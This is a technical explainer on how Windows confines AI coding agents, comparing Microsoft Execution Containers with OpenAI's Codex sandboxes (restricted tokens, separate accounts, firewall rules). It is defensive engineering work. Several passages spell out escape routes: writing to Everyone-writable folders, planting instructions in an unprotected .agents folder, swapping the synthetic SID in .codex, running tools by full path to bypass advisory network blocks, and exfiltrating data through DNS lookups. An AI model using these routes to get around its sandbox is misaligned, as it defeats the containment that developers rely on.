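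The policy is a file that lists what a command may read and change, and what it may do on the network and the screen. Microsoft's announcement of the October release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent needs to write to the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but must not change that configuration, even if a change looks like the quickest way to finish the job. A developer can express this by listing the code folder as writable and the configuration as read-only.

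MXC then has to enforce the file rules, and the code that Holmwood examined in June could do so in three ways. It chose the highest tier that the machine supported:

| Tier | How MXC enforces the file rules | When MXC uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Native API | MXC passes the whole policy to one Windows function, which creates the confined process | The installed version of Windows has the function |
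| 2. Brokered file system | MXC registers the permitted folders with a Windows broker, which controls the AppContainer's access to files | Tier 1 is missing, and the developer built MXC with an optional feature |
| 3. ACEs on host files | MXC adds entries for the package SID to the ACLs of the listed files and folders | Neither of the other tiers is available |

In tier 1, Windows itself builds the token, sets the file permissions and applies the interface limits. The function's name still began with "Experimental" in June, but Microsoft had published a reference page for it on 26 May. Holmwood took the page's publication as a strong sign that Microsoft would build the finished product on this function.

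Tier 2 doesn't change the ACLs on the developer's files, because the broker keeps the list of permitted folders. But the standard build didn't include tier 2, so a machine without the tier 1 function went straight to tier 3. In builds that do include it, according to Holmwood, MXC locates the broker's configuration program by getting the system folder's path from Windows rather than from an environment variable. An attacker who can alter environment variables therefore can't substitute another program or force MXC down to tier 3.

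Tier 3 is close to what OpenAI does with its synthetic SID. MXC writes ACL entries on the real files and has to remove them afterwards. A read-write folder gets an entry for reading, writing, executing and deleting, and a read-only folder gets one for reading and executing. Changing the ACLs of a large project can be slow, a drawback Wiesen also found in his own design.

The tiers change how MXC enforces a list of folders, but someone still has to write the list. MXC has functions that provide some help. In Microsoft's sample code, one takes the developer's environment variables and returns read-only paths for the tools it finds, and another returns the temporary folders. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes in the October release. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode does the same and records each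 refusal in a report. Permissive mode lets those operations through, unless another Windows protection stops them, and records them.

The two recording modes partly address Wiesen's objection. A developer can run the project's usual build in permissive mode, see which folders it opened and add them to the policy. This works well for a build that does the same thing every day, but less well when the agent chooses a tool it hasn't used before, because the record contains only what past commands opened. Permissive mode also gives little protection, so it's a poor choice for a newly downloaded package.

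### Copilot, Codex and the preview warning

Microsoft released an early preview of MXC in June 2026 and warned developers not to treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. It acknowledged that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive. MXC's process container, which is based on AppContainer, required Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. Microsoft announced the same month that GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, had adopted MXC's process isolation, although the warning still applied.

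Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October. The next day it released version 1.0.0 of the developer kit for Rust, .NET and Node.js, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that MXC became generally available on Windows 11. GitHub made Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC, generally available the same day.

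Removing the warning changed what Microsoft was willing to claim, but it isn't evidence that the sandbox withstands an attack. CodeReport Global points out that the descriptions of enforcement are Microsoft's own product claims. Holmwood's review is independent, but it covers the June code, and Holmwood deliberately leaves open whether the isolation holds. GitHub's documentation describes Copilot's sandbox only as lighter-weight isolation of processes and files, without a container or virtual machine.

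OpenAI has moved toward MXC too. In Microsoft's June announcement, Wiesen said that MXC allowed OpenAI to explore new ways for agents to generate and run code safely. Clubic reports that by October Microsoft was naming Codex among the products that support it. This doesn't mean MXC has replaced OpenAI's own design, since Wiesen's account of the Codex sandbox describes the elevated version as the current implementation and doesn't mention MXC. Adoption by two large coding agents suggests that AppContainer is workable for more of their tasks than Wiesen first judged. However, his objection depends mainly on how often an ordinary build fails inside AppContainer, and adoption doesn't establish that.

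## A restricted token on the user's own account

OpenAI's first working Windows sandbox for Codex, which it calls the unelevated sandbox, uses a restricted token and ACL entries and doesn't need administrator rights. It runs the agent's commands under the developer's own account, so it is a good test of what a token can do without a second account. It restricts writes well, apart from one known gap, but it doesn't restrict reads and can't reliably block network access.

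Wiesen describes the design. Much of the detail comes from *Windows Sandbox*, an alpha version of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI has since changed. Microsoft's disposable virtual machine has the same name but is unrelated.

### How Codex prepares and starts a command

Codex first creates a synthetic SID, which Wiesen calls sandbox-write. The alpha built it from four random numbers, so it is extremely unlikely to match a real account. Codex then adds an entry for this SID to the ACLs of the working directory and any other folder the developer has listed as writable. The entry lets the sandbox write, run and delete files, and subfolders inherit it. The alpha also added this entry to the developer's temporary folder. None of this needs an administrator, because developers can normally change the ACLs of their own folders.

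These entries remain after a command ends, so if Codex used the same SID for every project, an agent working on one project could also write to every other project where Codex had run. OpenAI's code had this weakness until OpenAI gave each workspace its own SID.

To start a command, the alpha makes a write-restricted copy of the harness's own token, setting flags that remove nearly all privileges and disable administrator rights. The copy's second list contains three SIDs: Everyone, the login session and sandbox-write. Read-only mode uses the same kind of token, but replaces sandbox-write with a different synthetic SID and doesn't grant that SID access to any folder.

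The table applies the two-check rule to six requests from a process with this token.

| Request, and the relevant entries in the ACL | Check against the ordinary SIDs | Check against the second list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the price list in the workspace (developer: read, write; sandbox-write: write) | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| Write a file in the workspace's .git folder (developer: read, write; sandbox-write: deny write) | Passes | Fails | Refused |
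| Write the photograph outside the workspace (developer: read, write) | Passes | Fails | Refused |
| Write to a scratch folder (Authenticated Users: read, write) | Passes | Fails | Refused |
| Write to a shared build folder (Everyone: read, write) | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| Read the developer's login key (developer: read, write) | Passes | Not made | Allowed |

### Protected folders inside the workspace

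Codex denies sandbox-write permission to write to three folders inside the workspace: .git, .codex and .agents. Git runs scripts called hooks from .git, so an agent that could write there could plant one that runs under the developer's ordinary token at the next commit. The other two folders hold project settings for Codex and material that agents read as instructions.

Windows' preferred order puts a folder's own access entries before inherited ones, so the denial on .git takes effect before the permission inherited from the workspace. The developer's own Git still works, because its token doesn't contain sandbox-write. But the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox, because committing requires writing to .git.

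The alpha shows why .codex needs protection. It kept the synthetic SID in a file in that folder, didn't yet deny writes to the folder, and copied whatever SID the file contained to the next token's second list. An agent could therefore have replaced the synthetic SID with the developer's own. Both checks would then have matched the developer's account, so the next command could have written almost anywhere the developer could.

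A denial also needs an existing folder, because Windows stores an ACL with the object it protects. When OpenAI added protection for .agents, its code applied the denial only if the folder existed. If a project had no .agents folder when Codex started, a sandboxed command could create one, which would inherit write access from the workspace, and fill it with instructions for a later session. If Codex then added the denial, the planted instructions would already be inside the protected folder.

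A harness can avoid this by creating the missing folders before the first command runs. That is simple for .agents, but an empty .git folder may cause problems for tools that use it to detect a Git repository.

### Why the second list includes Everyone and the login session

The second list seems to need only the sandbox-write SID to limit writing to a few folders. Wiesen doesn't explain the other two, but they are probably there for compatibility. A write-restricted token affects writing to every object that has an ACL, and ordinary programs write to more than files. They create named locks and shared memory to coordinate with each other, and they discard unwanted output by sending it to the null device.

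According to a comment in Chromium's source code, one of its less strict tokens needs the login session's SID to create such named objects. OpenAI's alpha also tries to give the login session access to the null device. The Everyone SID probably serves a similar purpose for objects that Windows lets any program write to. Without these two SIDs, Codex would have to add sandbox-write to the ACLs of many system objects, and an ordinary user can't change those ACLs. Microsoft also put both SIDs on the second list of its firewall service in Windows Vista.

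Some programs failed even with this list. In *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, a post inviting Codex users to try the feature, OpenAI warned that commands users expected to succeed might fail. One user replied that conda, a Python package tool, produced an error, apparently each time Codex ran a command.

### Folders that Everyone may write

Because the second list includes Everyone, the agent can write to any folder whose ACL lets Everyone write and contains no matching denial, even if Codex never granted sandbox-write any access to the folder. This follows from the formula for write-restricted tokens, G(E) ∩ (G(R) ∪ N). Everyone is now in both E, the ordinary SIDs, and R, the second list, so both checks pass.

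OpenAI disclosed this gap in its launch post, calling it the "current biggest caveat" and saying that it covers creating and deleting files as well as changing them. The harm depends on what the folder holds. The agent might spoil shared test data, or it could replace a program that the developer runs, and the replacement would later run outside the sandbox.

The gap is limited to folders whose ACL names Everyone. Many folders instead let Authenticated Users write, and that group isn't on the second list. A commenter under the launch post tested one such folder, C:\temp\Test, and Windows refused to let Codex's commands write there once they were running in the elevated sandbox, which has the same second list.

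Codex looks for exposed folders and warns the developer. In the alpha, the scan started from places such as the top of the C: drive, the developer's profile and the workspace. It checked at most 50 entries one level below each of them and stopped after five seconds or about 5,000 folders, so it could easily miss an exposed folder several levels down. The scan was written to stop Codex from running if it found an exposed folder, but OpenAI had switched that check off for ordinary commands. A later change, *more world-writable warning improvements*, made the warning show sample folders and report when the scan had failed.

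OpenAI's current guide, *Windows*, says the permissions on such folders are too broad for the sandbox to protect them fully, and advises removing Everyone's write access where appropriate. Codex could also deny sandbox-write on each folder, as it does for .git, but only if the developer is allowed to change the folder's ACL. On a company laptop, an administrator may control a shared folder's ACL, and the other people who use the folder may depend on its permissions.

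Before testing read-only mode, the test script for OpenAI's alpha checks whether a read-only command can write to the temporary folder. Permissions on some machines allow this, and on those machines the script skips the tests that pass only if a write is refused.

### Why reads stay open

Reading involves only the first check, and the agent still runs under the developer's account, so it can read the developer's documents, browser files and login keys, as well as the source code of other projects. Read-only mode removes only the permission to write, so the agent can still read all of this.

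ACL entries can't easily stop sandboxed commands from reading a key. If Codex denied the sandbox-write SID read access, this would have no effect, because Windows doesn't check the token's restricting SIDs for reads. If Codex denied the developer's own SID instead, the developer's programs would lose access too. A fully restricted token would apply the check to reads, but most tools would then fail to load.

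The limit also affects which policies a developer can choose. For instance, Codex's permission profiles can make the workspace writable but hide the .env files where many projects keep passwords. OpenAI says in its guide to those profiles that the unelevated sandbox can't enforce every such exception and that Codex refuses a policy it can't enforce. Refusing is safer than running the command with weaker limits, which could leave the developer believing that the passwords were hidden.

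### The developer's other processes

The two-check rule also determines what the agent can do to the developer's other programs. The ACL on each of these processes normally gives the developer's account full control. Inserting code into the developer's editor counts as writing, so under the write-restricted token it should fail unless the editor's ACL grants that right to a SID on the second list. Reading another process's memory needs only the first check, so the agent can probably read passwords from a program the developer has open, unless that program has tightened its own ACL.

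The login session's SID weakens the protection somewhat, because other programs may have granted the session access to objects they created. The Chromium comment that explains the need for this SID also recommends running the process at low integrity, so that it can't access objects created by other processes. Codex can't easily do that, because it would require relabeling the workspace, an approach OpenAI had already rejected. Codex now puts the agent's windows on a private desktop by default, which the alpha didn't do.

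A sandboxed process can also send requests to an unrestricted one, which then acts on its behalf. OpenAI's early *Windows Sandbox Status* describes a command that opened a web address in the developer's browser because Windows Explorer, running outside the sandbox, carried out the request. Neither access check prevents this, since the process that carries out the request has the developer's ordinary token. Preventing it would require limiting which programs the agent can send requests to.

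### Network blocking that programs can ignore

Broad read access would matter less if the agent couldn't send anything out. The unelevated sandbox tries to block outbound traffic by setting the proxy environment variables to a dead address. It also makes Git's encrypted remote connections fail immediately, and the alpha set several package managers to offline mode.

Codex also places stub programs ahead of the real tools for remote login and file copying. When the agent runs one of these tools by name, Windows finds the stub first, and the stub exits with an error. The developer can then decide whether to approve the connection.

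Wiesen calls these measures "advisory" because they work only if a program cooperates. A program can ignore the proxy variables, and it can bypass the stubs by starting the real login tool from its full path.

The alpha had another weakness, particularly on company machines. It set the main proxy variables only if they were empty. If a developer had already set them to reach the internet through a company proxy, the alpha left that proxy's address in place, and programs that obeyed the variables could still connect.

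### What a firewall rule can match

Windows Firewall controls a process's connections from outside that process, so it could have enforced the block. But Wiesen found that OpenAI couldn't have written a suitable rule for this design, even with the administrator rights generally needed to add one.

Suppose a developer has a browser open and is running Python in a terminal while the agent runs Python as well. The rule should block the agent's Python and any other process the agent starts, but leave the developer's programs alone. Wiesen considered several things that a rule could match:

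| What the rule matches | What it would do |
|---|---|
| The developer's account | Block the agent, but also the browser and the developer's own Python |
| The program codex.exe | Block the harness, but not the Git and Python processes that it starts |
| The program python.exe | Block both copies of Python, but not the agent's Git |
| Port 443, which most websites use | Block most web traffic on the machine, but leave the agent other ports |
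| The sandbox-write SID | Block only the agent, but Windows Firewall can't match a SID on the second list |

Blocking codex.exe would also cut the harness off from the model, which runs in the cloud. A rule for python.exe would be easy to evade, because the agent can copy Python into the workspace under another name and run the copy. Combining conditions wouldn't help either, because the agent's Python and the developer's run the same program file under the same account and may connect to the same port. The agent's process differs in having a restricted token, but the rule can't match on that.

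OpenAI's alpha code restricts a copy of the harness's own token. It doesn't create an AppContainer profile, although OpenAI's early documentation described the token as derived from one, so a firewall rule has no AppContainer package SID to match. OpenAI's redesign runs the commands under a separate account, which a rule can match.

### Where the unelevated sandbox is still useful

OpenAI now prefers the elevated sandbox and describes the unelevated one as a weaker fallback. Codex switches to the fallback when it can't complete the elevated setup, for instance because company policy blocks new accounts or firewall changes. A developer on such a machine may not be able to get an administrator's approval quickly, and the unelevated sandbox is better than running Codex without limits.

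A restricted token is most useful against accidental mistakes, such as a mistyped path that would otherwise delete the developer's photographs. Even the advisory network controls help with such mistakes. If the agent tries to upload code with Git when the task didn't call for it, the upload will probably fail, and the developer can decide whether to allow it.

A hostile package is much harder to contain. Its setup script can read the developer's login keys and send them out over its own connection while passing both access checks. An attacker who manipulates the model through a web page can try to do the same. In both cases the sandbox still protects most of the files outside the workspace from damage, but it can't be relied on to keep them secret.

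A developer who has to use this mode can reduce the risk by keeping valuable keys off the machine and reviewing new packages before the agent installs them. If neither native sandbox is good enough, OpenAI still recommends the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

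## A separate local account as a boundary

The unelevated sandbox doesn't restrict reads and can't reliably block network access because the agent shares the developer's account. To separate them, an administrator creates a dedicated local account, and the harness runs the model's commands under that account. Windows then separates the agent from the developer as it would two people who share a computer.

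Windows makes the ordinary access check, with a single list of SIDs that contains the agent account's SID instead of the developer's.

Because a separate account has no second list limiting its access, it can give an agent access that the developer lacks, which a restricted token can't do. For example, if an administrator lets the agent account read a folder that is closed to the developer, the agent can read it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states the principle that an agent must not have more permissions than the user who started it, but with separate accounts, whoever grants the permissions has to uphold it.

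### What a new standard account can't reach

A standard account is one without administrator rights. By default, a process running under a new standard account can't reach several things that belong to the developer:

- **The profile folder.** Its ACL normally names only the developer, administrators and the system, so the agent can't open documents, photographs or login keys stored there.
- **The registry hive.** This is the part of the registry that holds one user's settings, including commands that run when that user signs in.
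- **Stored secrets.** Windows' Data Protection API (DPAPI) encrypts passwords for browsers and other programs with keys tied to the user's account. Another account can't decrypt them even if it obtains a copy of the file.
- **The login session.** The developer's network drives and existing sign-ins to company servers belong to this session.
- **Running processes.** The ACL on the developer's editor doesn't name the agent account, so the agent can neither change the editor's memory nor read it.

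The table compares a separate local account with the write-restricted token from the previous section, which leaves the agent running under the developer's account. The workspace's ACL also contains an entry for the sandbox, naming either the synthetic SID or the agent account.

| Object and the rights in its ACL | Write-restricted token, developer's account | Ordinary token, agent's account |
|---|---|---|
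| Price list in the workspace (developer and sandbox: read, write) | read, write | read, write |
| Login key in the profile (developer: read, write) | read | nothing |
| Windows library (Users: read) | read | read |
| Scratch folder (Authenticated Users: read, write) | read | read, write |
| Shared build folder (Everyone: read, write) | read, write | read, write |

The account protects the login key, but protects the scratch folder less well than the restricted token does. The agent account has only one list, which includes Authenticated Users, while the restricted token has a second list that omits it. This difference also affects source code, because on a typical Windows installation, a folder that a developer creates directly under C:\ inherits an entry that lets Authenticated Users change its contents. If a developer keeps every project in C:\src, the agent account can therefore change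 all of them, even though the developer never explicitly gave it access.

A separate account also lets the developer hide a single file in the workspace from the agent. For example, the developer can deny the agent's SID read access to a .env file of passwords, which the unelevated sandbox can't do. Because the developer owns the file, the agent can't change its ACL unless someone has given the agent that right.

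### What stays open

Like any standard account, the agent account belongs to Users, Authenticated Users and Everyone, so it can run programs installed for the whole machine and read most of Windows' own files. Compilers and libraries therefore load without the startup failures that a fully restricted token causes. But the agent can't use tools that the developer installed in their own profile, such as a personal copy of Python, until someone shares them or installs them again.

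Many local services accept requests from any user. Some run with more rights than the agent, so a flaw in one of them can give the agent those rights. If a developer's test database accepts local connections without a password, the agent can read the data without exploiting a flaw, because no ACL controls the connection.

A separate account doesn't necessarily isolate the desktop either. If a harness starts a process under the second account but on the developer's desktop, as Windows' "Run as different user" command does, the process shares the developer's clipboard and can send messages to the developer's windows. The harness still needs a private desktop and job limits, or a separate login session.

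The agent's account and the developer's account share a kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can reach the developer's account. A new account also has unrestricted internet access until someone adds a firewall rule.

### A firewall rule that matches the agent

Once the agent and the developer have different accounts, a simple firewall rule can block outgoing connections from the agent's account. Wiesen couldn't write this rule for the unelevated sandbox.

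Windows Firewall lets an administrator limit a rule to specific local users with a small ACL. When a process tries to connect, Windows compares its token with that ACL. A rule for the agent account covers Git, Python and every helper they start, even a renamed copy of Python, because they all run under that account. The developer's browser keeps working because it runs under a different SID.

The rule against the agent account may not stop the agent from looking up internet addresses, because Windows normally does this through a shared service that runs under a different account. An attacker who controls a domain can use these lookups to extract small amounts of data, by having the agent look up names that contain the data. The rule also doesn't cover a package already running under the developer's account, or any service that will fetch a page on request.

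Allowing only some websites is harder than blocking all of them, because firewall rules work on network addresses and many unrelated sites share an address. A harness can instead let the account connect only to a proxy, which checks the name of each site. The firewall blocks every other route, so a program that ignores its proxy settings cannot connect.

### Whose name appears in the log

If an administrator turns on the relevant auditing, Windows records the account's SID when a process starts or opens a file. The unelevated sandbox runs the agent under the developer's account, so Windows records the developer's SID whether the developer or the agent deleted a file. If the agent has a dedicated account, Windows records that account's SID for the agent's actions. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) presents this as one purpose of agent accounts.

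If three agents share an account, the log doesn't show which of them deleted a file. If the harness creates an account for each task and then removes it, old entries contain a SID that no longer has a name. Windows doesn't reuse SIDs, so each entry still identifies a single account, but the harness has to keep its own record of which task had which SID.

The separate account also identifies the agent only on the local machine. If the agent uploads code with the developer's GitHub key, GitHub attributes the upload to the developer. The agent needs its own identity with the remote service for its actions there to be recorded separately.

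### How earlier systems shared files between accounts

The idea is much older than AI agents, and the recurring difficulty has been letting the confined program reach the files it legitimately needs.

Unix administrators have long run each network service under its own account, so that an attacker who takes over a web server can access the web server's files but not the administrator's. Some early systems ran several services under one account called "nobody". This saved effort, but an attacker who controlled one service could interfere with the others, so separate accounts became the usual practice.

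Unix administrators put a service and its maintainers in a common group so they can share files. This often fails when the service creates a file that the group can't write, because the maintainers then can't edit it. Windows avoids part of the problem because new files inherit ACL entries from their folder. But a file moved from elsewhere on the same drive can keep its old ACL. If a package manager builds a library in the agent's temporary folder and moves it into the workspace, the developer may be unable to open it.

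Since 2022, Git has by default refused to work in a repository that another account owns, because settings inside a repository can make Git run programs. This protects people who share a machine, but it also stops an agent account from using Git in the developer's project until someone marks the folder as trusted.

OpenSSH, the remote-login software, instead shared almost no files. Its server needs full rights to sign people in, but it also has to read data from strangers. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman explain in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) how they split these jobs between two processes. One handles the stranger's data under an account with no privileges, inside an empty folder. The other, called the monitor, keeps full rights and answers a short list of requests, such as checking a password or signing a message with the server's key. It accepts each request only at the proper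 stage of the login.

After a successful login, the software starts a new process under that user's account and passes it the state of the connection. An attacker who takes over the process that reads data before login can access only an empty folder and send the monitor a few types of request. On servers with privilege separation, a serious flaw disclosed in 2002 exposed only this restricted process.

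OpenSSH could rely on a few fixed requests because its developers knew exactly what the unprivileged process needed. A coding agent may open thousands of files in an unpredictable order, so a harness has to share a whole folder.

Android gives each ordinary app a separate account, with its own Linux user ID, at installation. The kernel keeps apps out of each other's private folders. Early versions let an app make a file readable by every other app, and developers exposed private data that way. Android 7 made such attempts fail in apps that targeted that version. The preferred method is for one app to give another temporary access to a particular file.

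Android phones also had a shared storage area for photographs and downloads, where any app with the storage permission could read most of what other apps had saved. Google began to restrict this in Android 10. The user IDs worked throughout, but they couldn't protect files that apps saved in this shared area. A project in C:\src is similarly exposed to other local accounts.

The closest precedent on Windows is Polaris (Stiegler, Karp, Yee and colleagues at HP Labs, 2006). It ran unmodified Windows XP programs, such as Excel, under restricted accounts. When the user opened a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a location Excel's account could access, opened the copy in Excel and copied any changes back to the original. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that file but not the user's other documents.

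In Polaris, opening a file also granted access to it, so the user had no permission settings to manage. That works well when a person chooses each document, but less well for a test suite, where one command reads hundreds of source files that nobody has opened by hand. Copying the whole project would tie access to the task again, but the harness would then have to merge the agent's changes with any edits the developer made in the meantime.

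### Microsoft's agent accounts and agent workspace

Microsoft announced its own version in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. Microsoft gives such an agent a standard account. The agent and the programs it drives run under that account in a separate login session, called an agent workspace. The workspace has its own desktop, so the agent can work in one window while the user types in another, and the user can watch or take over.

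The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the machine. Because the agent is signed in as a second user, Windows may warn "Someone else is still using this PC" at shutdown, which Microsoft lists as a known issue in the preview.

An agent account can't open most of the user's profile, but Copilot Actions is supposed to organise the user's files, so Microsoft made an exception for six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the November test build, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six. Windows Latest called the workspace a "potential security disaster". A later preview lets the user decide for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice covers the six folders as a group, so a user who lets an agent sort photographs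 also gives it access to Documents.

Once the user agrees, much of the account's protection for personal files is gone. An agent misled by a malicious web page could read a tax return in Documents or replace an installer in Downloads, which the user might then run with full rights. The account still protects the rest of the profile, including the folders where browsers keep passwords and developers usually keep login keys. Microsoft confirms that, outside the profile, agents can open whatever all authenticated users can, such as the public user folders.

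### MXC session isolation

MXC makes accounts of this kind available to other developers. Unlike the process container described earlier, a session container runs the command under a different account in a separate login session. In the June 2026 code that Holmwood examined, a full run had six steps:

1. MXC registers the harness with Windows.
2. It asks Windows to create an agent user, and Windows picks the account name.
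3. It shares the folders that the harness requested, since the new user has no access to the developer's own.
4. It starts a login session for the agent user.
5. It runs the command there and relays input and output between the two sessions.
6. It stops the session and removes the user.

A harness can also keep the session open and run many commands before the last step. Microsoft intends this for long tasks and for agents that need a desktop. The shared folders need to be chosen carefully, because the agent gets access to everything inside them, including subfolders.

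The main uncertainty is what else the agent user can do. The user's token was set by a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released, rather than by MXC's code, so Holmwood left open whether the user was an ordinary local account or something narrower. This determines, for example, whether the agent can change a project in C:\src that the harness never shared. The agent accounts of 2025 were standard accounts, but MXC's may not be.

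In June, session isolation was experimental and required a test build of Windows. Microsoft planned to support only sessions without a visible desktop at first. Clubic reports that the general release of 7 October includes session containers with their own desktop and clipboard, and that only the small virtual machines are still experimental. ilSoftware.it describes a separate Windows account running in an independent session. Neither article lists the account's groups or privileges, so a developer who depends on this boundary would need to inspect the token on the Windows version in use.

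Attribution is less ready. Microsoft plans for Windows to tie everything in a session to either a local identity or one from Entra, its identity service for organisations. An Entra identity could also let company services beyond the laptop tell the agent from the employee. In October, *Microsoft Execution Containers* said that Entra would "soon" help to distinguish the two, and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that Microsoft had left these identity controls for later.

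Microsoft may not give coding agents separate accounts by default. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent, such as GitHub Copilot, as running in the user's own session, with labels on its processes and tokens for attribution. The agent's tool calls can run in either kind of container, but if the harness uses the process container, the commands still run under the developer's identity.

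### How many accounts to create

Windows separates accounts but does little to separate processes running under the same account. If two agents share an account, each can normally read and change the other's files, open its processes and decrypt its stored secrets. A developer therefore has to decide which tasks can share an account.

| Arrangement | What can still mix | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
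| One account for the machine | All agents, projects and tasks | One setup, with administrator approval |
| One account per agent | Different tasks by the same agent | An account and a set of permissions for each agent |
| One account per task | Only processes within the task, apart from shared folders | Creating, preparing and removing an account each time |

A single account is adequate if the main worry is that an agent will damage the developer's personal files, but it offers weak protection if the agent works for several clients. Suppose the harness gives the account access to one client's project on Monday and another's on Tuesday. Unless the harness revokes the first permission, a malicious package in Tuesday's project can read Monday's code.

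The agent workspace uses one account per agent, so permissions given to Copilot don't automatically pass to another company's agent. Separate accounts also make the log easier to read, but they don't protect one of an agent's tasks from the next. A package that Copilot installs on Monday can leave a startup script in the agent's profile, and the script can run on Tuesday when Copilot opens an unrelated project.

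MXC's sequence can create a new user for each task, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) notes that every session runs under its own identity. Removing the user should end its access to the shared folders, but changes made there remain, so a harmful test script written on Monday will still be in the workspace on Tuesday.

A fresh account mostly complicates routine work. It has no cached packages or tool settings, so the first build may be slow or fail. Creating local accounts also normally requires administrator rights, so a harness that creates one for every task needs a privileged service. A flaw in that service could be worse than the mixing that separate accounts prevent. MXC leaves account creation to Windows, which is probably safer than having each harness build its own service.

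One account per agent seems a reasonable compromise for a developer working on one project with familiar packages. One account per task is worth the delay when the agent handles an unknown package or another client's code. Codex's elevated sandbox instead reuses its accounts and adds a restricted token. The token's synthetic SIDs can stop a command in one workspace from writing to another, but not from reading it.

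## A restricted token under a separate account

Codex's elevated sandbox runs each command under a dedicated local account with a write-restricted token. The account makes up for the token's weaknesses by giving Windows Firewall a SID to match and keeping the agent out of files that only the developer may open. The token limits writes to a few chosen folders, even if the account has permission to write elsewhere.

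The formula for a write-restricted token is still G(E) ∩ (G(R) ∪ N), but E, the set of the token's ordinary SIDs, now contains the SID of the agent's account instead of the developer's.

| Object and the rights in its ACL | Restricted token, developer's account | Ordinary token, agent's account | Restricted token, agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list in the workspace (developer, agent's account and synthetic SID: read, write) | read, write | read, write | read, write |
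| Login key in the developer's profile (developer: read, write) | read | nothing | nothing |
| Another project in C:\src (Authenticated Users: read, write) | read | read, write | read |
| Shared build folder (Everyone: read, write) | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Internet connection | no reliable block | firewall can block it | firewall can block it |

The price list's permissions now need two entries, one for each access check. When the agent ran as the developer, it passed the ordinary check because the developer could already write to the file. The agent's own account starts without that right, so the harness has to grant write access to both the account and the synthetic SID.

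The agent can still write to the shared build folder because Everyone is on both lists. OpenAI narrowed this gap in November 2025, according to *Commit graph*, a log of changes to its sandbox code. Codex now adds entries that deny its synthetic SIDs write access to such folders, but this protects only the folders its scan finds.

### Codex's two accounts

Codex creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outbound connections from CodexSandboxOffline, but CodexSandboxOnline has no such rule. Codex uses the online account when a command's permission profile grants network access, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026).

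Wiesen doesn't explain why OpenAI chose two accounts, but with only one, Codex would have had to change the firewall rule whenever a command needed the network, which normally requires an administrator. The change would also have given network access to every other process running under that account. Having two accounts lets Codex choose one for each command without changing any rule.

Network access is all or nothing, because the firewall lets CodexSandboxOnline connect to any address. The rule that blocks CodexSandboxOffline must also contain that account's current SID. If an administrator deletes the account and Codex creates it again, the new account has a new SID, and a rule for the old one would not block it. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the setup program to find and update the existing rule in this case.

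Codex treats both accounts alike for file access. They belong to a group called SandboxUsers, and Codex names this group in ACLs instead of each account. The synthetic SIDs on the token separate one workspace from another. However, according to *Commit graph*, the temporary folder and any extra writable folders share a single synthetic SID across the whole installation. A command in one project can therefore leave a file in the temporary folder that a command in another project changes or runs.

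### Four layers, from harness to command

Wiesen divides the elevated sandbox into four layers:

| Layer | Identity it runs under | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| codex.exe, the harness | The developer | Passes on the model's commands and returns the results |
| codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe | An administrator | Creates the accounts, firewall rules and ACL entries |
| codex-command-runner.exe | A sandbox account, with its ordinary token | Builds the restricted token and starts the command |
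| The command, such as Git or Python | The same sandbox account, with the restricted token | Does the work |

The word "elevated" describes only the setup program, which doesn't take part in ordinary launches. Vaughan's diagram also labels the command runner as elevated, but according to Wiesen, the runner has only the sandbox account's rights.

OpenAI made setup a separate program partly so that Windows would ask for an administrator's approval only when necessary. The harness can then run without administrator rights. Slow setup work can also continue after codex.exe exits.

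The runner needs protection from the commands it starts, because it has the sandbox account's full rights. If a command could replace the runner's program file, the replacement would run at the next launch without the restricted token. Codex keeps a copy of the runner in the .sandbox-bin folder, where the sandbox accounts can read and run it but not change it. OpenAI originally made the copy because the sandbox accounts couldn't run programs from the folder where Windows installs the Codex app.

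Codex's file-editing tool also runs under the sandbox account, so edits the model makes with it are subject to the same access checks as edits made with shell commands.

### Why the harness can't start the command itself

Wiesen first hoped that codex.exe could launch the command with three calls. It would log in to the sandbox account with LogonUserW, which returns a token. It would then make a restricted copy of the token with CreateRestrictedToken and pass the copy to CreateProcessAsUserW, which would start the process under it. Codex could create the restricted token but couldn't reliably start a process with it.

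A program that calls this function typically needs the SE_INCREASE_QUOTA_NAME privilege and may also need SE_ASSIGNPRIMARYTOKEN_NAME, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessAsUserA function (processthreadsapi.h)*. Without the necessary privilege, the call fails with error 1314. SE_ASSIGNPRIMARYTOKEN_NAME lets a program choose the token under which another process runs, and Microsoft notes that usually only system code and services running as LocalSystem, Windows' own service account, hold it. Administrators don't hold it by default, so running codex.exe as an administrator wouldn't normally help.

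The unelevated sandbox can rely on Microsoft's exception for restricted copies of the caller's own token because codex.exe runs as the developer. The exception doesn't apply to Wiesen's three-call plan, because the restricted token there is a copy of the sandbox account's token.

According to a comment in the source code of ReactOS, an open-source reimplementation of Windows, a program can assign a "child" of its own token, or a "sibling" made from the same parent, without the privilege. The Windows kernel requires the privilege for an unrelated token. LogonUserW returns an unrelated token because Windows creates a new one for each login.

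The rule applies even though the sandbox account has far less access than the developer, because Windows checks where a token came from, not how much it allows. This is probably the only workable test. To compare the access of two accounts, Windows would have to examine every ACL on the machine, whereas a restricted copy of a token can never allow more than the original.

### The launch, call by call

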